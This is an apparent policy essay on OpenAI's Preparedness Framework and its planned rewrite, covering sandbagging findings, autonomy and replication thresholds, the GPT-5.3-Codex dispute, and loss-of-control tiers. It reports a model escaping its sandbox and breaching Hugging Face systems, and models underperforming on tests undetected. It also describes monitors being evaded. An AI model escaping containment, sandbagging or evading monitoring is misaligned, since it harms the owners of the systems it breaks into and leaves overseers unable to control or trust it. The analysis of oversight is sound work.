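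These promises include no deadlines, thresholds or required tests. OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each major release only for the Tracked Categories. It has published some results on the Research Categories too, such as its finding that GPT-6 Astra could, when told to, do badly on a test without being detected.

The "potential responses" are more specific, but OpenAI doesn't say how strong the evidence must be before it uses them, and calling them "potential" means it may choose not to. The response to sandbagging is the easiest to apply. GPT-6 Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold for High on research debugging, possibly by only one bug. If OpenAI had found signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, it could have assumed a score a few bugs higher, which might have changed the rating.

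### Why nuclear weapons moved

OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear threats mainly because a working weapon is very hard to build, even though some basic design information is public, and because the company can't fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

The second reason is more convincing. Biological weapons also require materials and equipment, though much less of both, and OpenAI still tracks them. But OpenAI can't grade a model's answers about bomb design without an answer key that it isn't allowed to see.

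Both reasons are weaker for radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so it needs neither fissile material nor a secret design. OpenAI calls nuclear and radiological risks related but distinct, and it sensibly gives nuclear weapons priority because they would probably do far more harm. A dirty bomb might well kill fewer than the thousands of people that version 2 requires for severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't make this argument, and the obstacles it describes apply mostly to building a nuclear weapon.

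OpenAI still builds safeguards to stop its models from answering high-risk questions about weapons, and it tests how well the models refuse. But those tests don't measure how much a model could help someone who got past its refusals. Mowshowitz can "live with" the change because he considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats and thinks nuclear weapons are still getting enough attention.

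The *Frontier Governance Framework* still has this gap. It lists nuclear and radiological attacks among the risks it covers, but its two higher CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI repeats its explanation from version 2 and promises more work on threat models.

### Do autonomy and replication belong in the top tier?

OpenAI said it moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the second tier because the threat models for them were too immature. Mowshowitz called this clearly untrue. He wrote that autonomy was developing quickly and that a report published that week on RepliBench, a new benchmark, showed that models were close to being able to replicate on their own. He also considers replication dangerous enough to track without a separate account of what the copies would do.

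OpenAI's definition of the category requires much more than replication. The model's crimes have to add up to severe harm, and it has to replicate and cause that harm without any capability that OpenAI already tracks. Breaking into other people's servers to make room for its copies, for instance, would come under cybersecurity. That leaves a system that supports itself by earning money or deceiving people, and then causes thousands of deaths or enormous economic damage without hacking or biological weapons. Arguably, nobody has a good threat model for this.

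But OpenAI created much of that difficulty by defining the category so narrowly. It could have set an earlier threshold, reached when a model can rent a server, install a working copy of itself and keep the copy running for a week. The Beta's Critical level for autonomy hadn't required the copies to do any harm. OpenAI's listed response to replication is to start tracking it, which Mowshowitz already wanted, but OpenAI doesn't say what finding would lead it to do so.

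His objection is stronger for long-range autonomy, where the harmful task can be one that OpenAI already understands, such as a cyberattack, and the question is whether a model can complete it without direction. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers part of this. A model can reach it by automating "end-to-end cyber operations" against reasonably well-defended targets, which takes considerable autonomy. But a model can also reach High just by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, which is weaker evidence that it can carry out a whole attack.

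### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, this overlap reportedly led to a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A watchdog group argued that the rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which the company had no settled way to measure.

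Both positions have some basis in the same table row in version 2. In the column listing safeguards for a High cybersecurity rating, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. But in the column describing the risk, its warning about models that bypass sandboxes or monitoring begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

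The watchdog's reading is more natural, because a reader would expect any exception to appear next to the requirement. OpenAI could point to its listed response to long-range autonomy, which requires a misalignment report for any model rated High or Critical in a Tracked Category. That response might seem redundant if a High cybersecurity rating already required misalignment safeguards, but it would still add something for biology and self-improvement, where a High rating doesn't specifically require them.

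An appendix to version 2 weakens OpenAI's reading further. OpenAI lists five claims there that it could use to show that its protection against a misaligned model is good enough:

- The model can't carry out tasks autonomously.
- It consistently acts on human values.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems can detect and stop harmful actions.
- The model lacks the access it would need to cause harm.

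The procedure therefore already includes autonomy, since OpenAI can meet the requirement by showing that a model lacks it. Without a reliable test for autonomy, OpenAI has to support one of the other claims, such as that its monitoring works. But OpenAI reads the requirement as applying only after it finds that a model is autonomous, and on that reading, lacking a test makes it less likely that OpenAI will have to add safeguards.

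OpenAI is more cautious in other cases. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The same approach to long-range autonomy would have settled the dispute in the watchdog's favour.

This doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous or that OpenAI used it without protection. OpenAI said in August that it had long monitored its internal coding agents, which might have met the requirement. Outsiders can't easily judge this because OpenAI interprets its own rules. Under version 2, employees can report a suspected violation, but the company investigates it.

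### What happened at Hugging Face

After OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI wasn't monitoring its model when it escaped from the sandbox. According to Constantin, Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly frontier models in internal use and large reinforcement learning runs. It hadn't monitored every training run or other use of a model with access to tools.

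The breach caused far less damage than what version 2 calls severe harm. But a model that breaks into another company's systems without being told to comes close to OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy. This supports Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI should have measured autonomy for every release within the framework's scope. Such tests might still have missed the danger, since this model hadn't been released and OpenAI can also misjudge test results. They would at least have given the company a regular reason to check its assumptions.

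California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That figure is an allegation and depends on what the state counts as an incident.

### What outside assessors will examine

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements fit its promise to study the Research Categories with external experts, although OpenAI connects the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety.

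Apollo's work is the most relevant to sandbagging and undermining safeguards. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and will assess four claims:

1. Training didn't give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour.
3. The models haven't attempted it during internal use.
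4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second claim will be hard to establish if a model can detect tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing so than GPT-6 Astra did. Evidence from internal use partly avoids this problem because the model is doing real work, but it can reveal only the attempts that OpenAI recorded and someone later recognised. The evidence for the third claim therefore depends on the fourth.

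METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. That is a firmer promise than publishing summaries "where feasible". However, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

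### The loss-of-control tiers

OpenAI addresses many of the same risks in the *Frontier Governance Framework* under "loss of control", which it defines as the risk that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition also includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

| Tier | How well the model works alone | How well it deceives or evades control |
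|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks with many steps, but not at an expert's level | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations, and may subtly underperform when told to |
| 2 | Is about as effective as an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning, and can hide software flaws from expert reviewers |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion, and the model can acquire resources despite active countermeasures |

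These tiers include parts of every Research Category except nuclear and radiological threats. Sandbagging appears in tier 1, software sabotage in tier 2 and resource acquisition in tier 3, while autonomy increases across the tiers. OpenAI also counts self-improvement as a source of this risk.

Combining these abilities brings back a problem that OpenAI had solved in version 2 by splitting up the Beta's model autonomy category. A model might evade monitoring at the level of tier 2 but work less well than an expert. OpenAI doesn't explain which tier would then apply. The safest rule would be to use the higher tier, because a model doesn't have to be an expert at everything to escape control.

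OpenAI commits to more for loss of control than for the Research Categories. It estimates how likely and how severe a loss of control would be, and documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. In some cases, it also assesses models that only its own staff use, because a model might get around their oversight. After an incident, it investigates the cause and checks whether the law requires a report to the authorities.

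OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, and it doesn't tie any of them to a particular safeguard. Someone who learned that a model had reached tier 2 still wouldn't know whether OpenAI could release it.

### What will the rewritten framework cover?

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, citing rapid progress in its internal research, the Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability. It also said the risks of developing and testing models inside the company were growing. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. According to Axios, OpenAI stressed that its new safety measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach.

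The breach exposed a weakness in version 2, which ties most of its safeguards below the Critical level to a model's release. OpenAI hadn't released the model that caused the damage at Hugging Face.

The framework's basic approach dates from 2023, but OpenAI introduced the five criteria and the Research Categories in April 2025 and revised the thresholds at the same time. Axios and Constantin both write that most of the framework dates from 2023, which understates these changes. Astra crossed a threshold that was less than 18 months old. OpenAI also promised in version 2 to review the document at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026 anyway.

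OpenAI has described its aims for the new version only in general terms. It wants the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and to take better account of future models and the environments they work in. Under the current rules, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework before leadership decides on them.

No new version of the Preparedness Framework had appeared by 1 December 2026, but OpenAI had already changed some of its practices. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power. It said it was working on "a framework to codify these practices", which may or may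 not be the new Preparedness Framework.

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI said a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet fully trust a model's alignment. It has its strongest models try to break out of the system, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. It also tests how easily monitors can spot unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

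This is much closer to what critics wanted for the autonomy and undermining-safeguards categories. OpenAI now routinely checks for some of these dangers during development, whereas version 2 of the framework offers only a "potential response". But these practices aren't yet part of the framework, so its thresholds and its procedure for making changes don't apply to them.

OpenAI's August post doesn't mention persuasion, and its plans for the rewrite give no sign that the category will return. Its new safeguards are mostly meant to catch models that exceed their authority by breaking into a system or deceiving their overseers. A model that follows a customer's instructions to change voters' minds could pass all of those checks.
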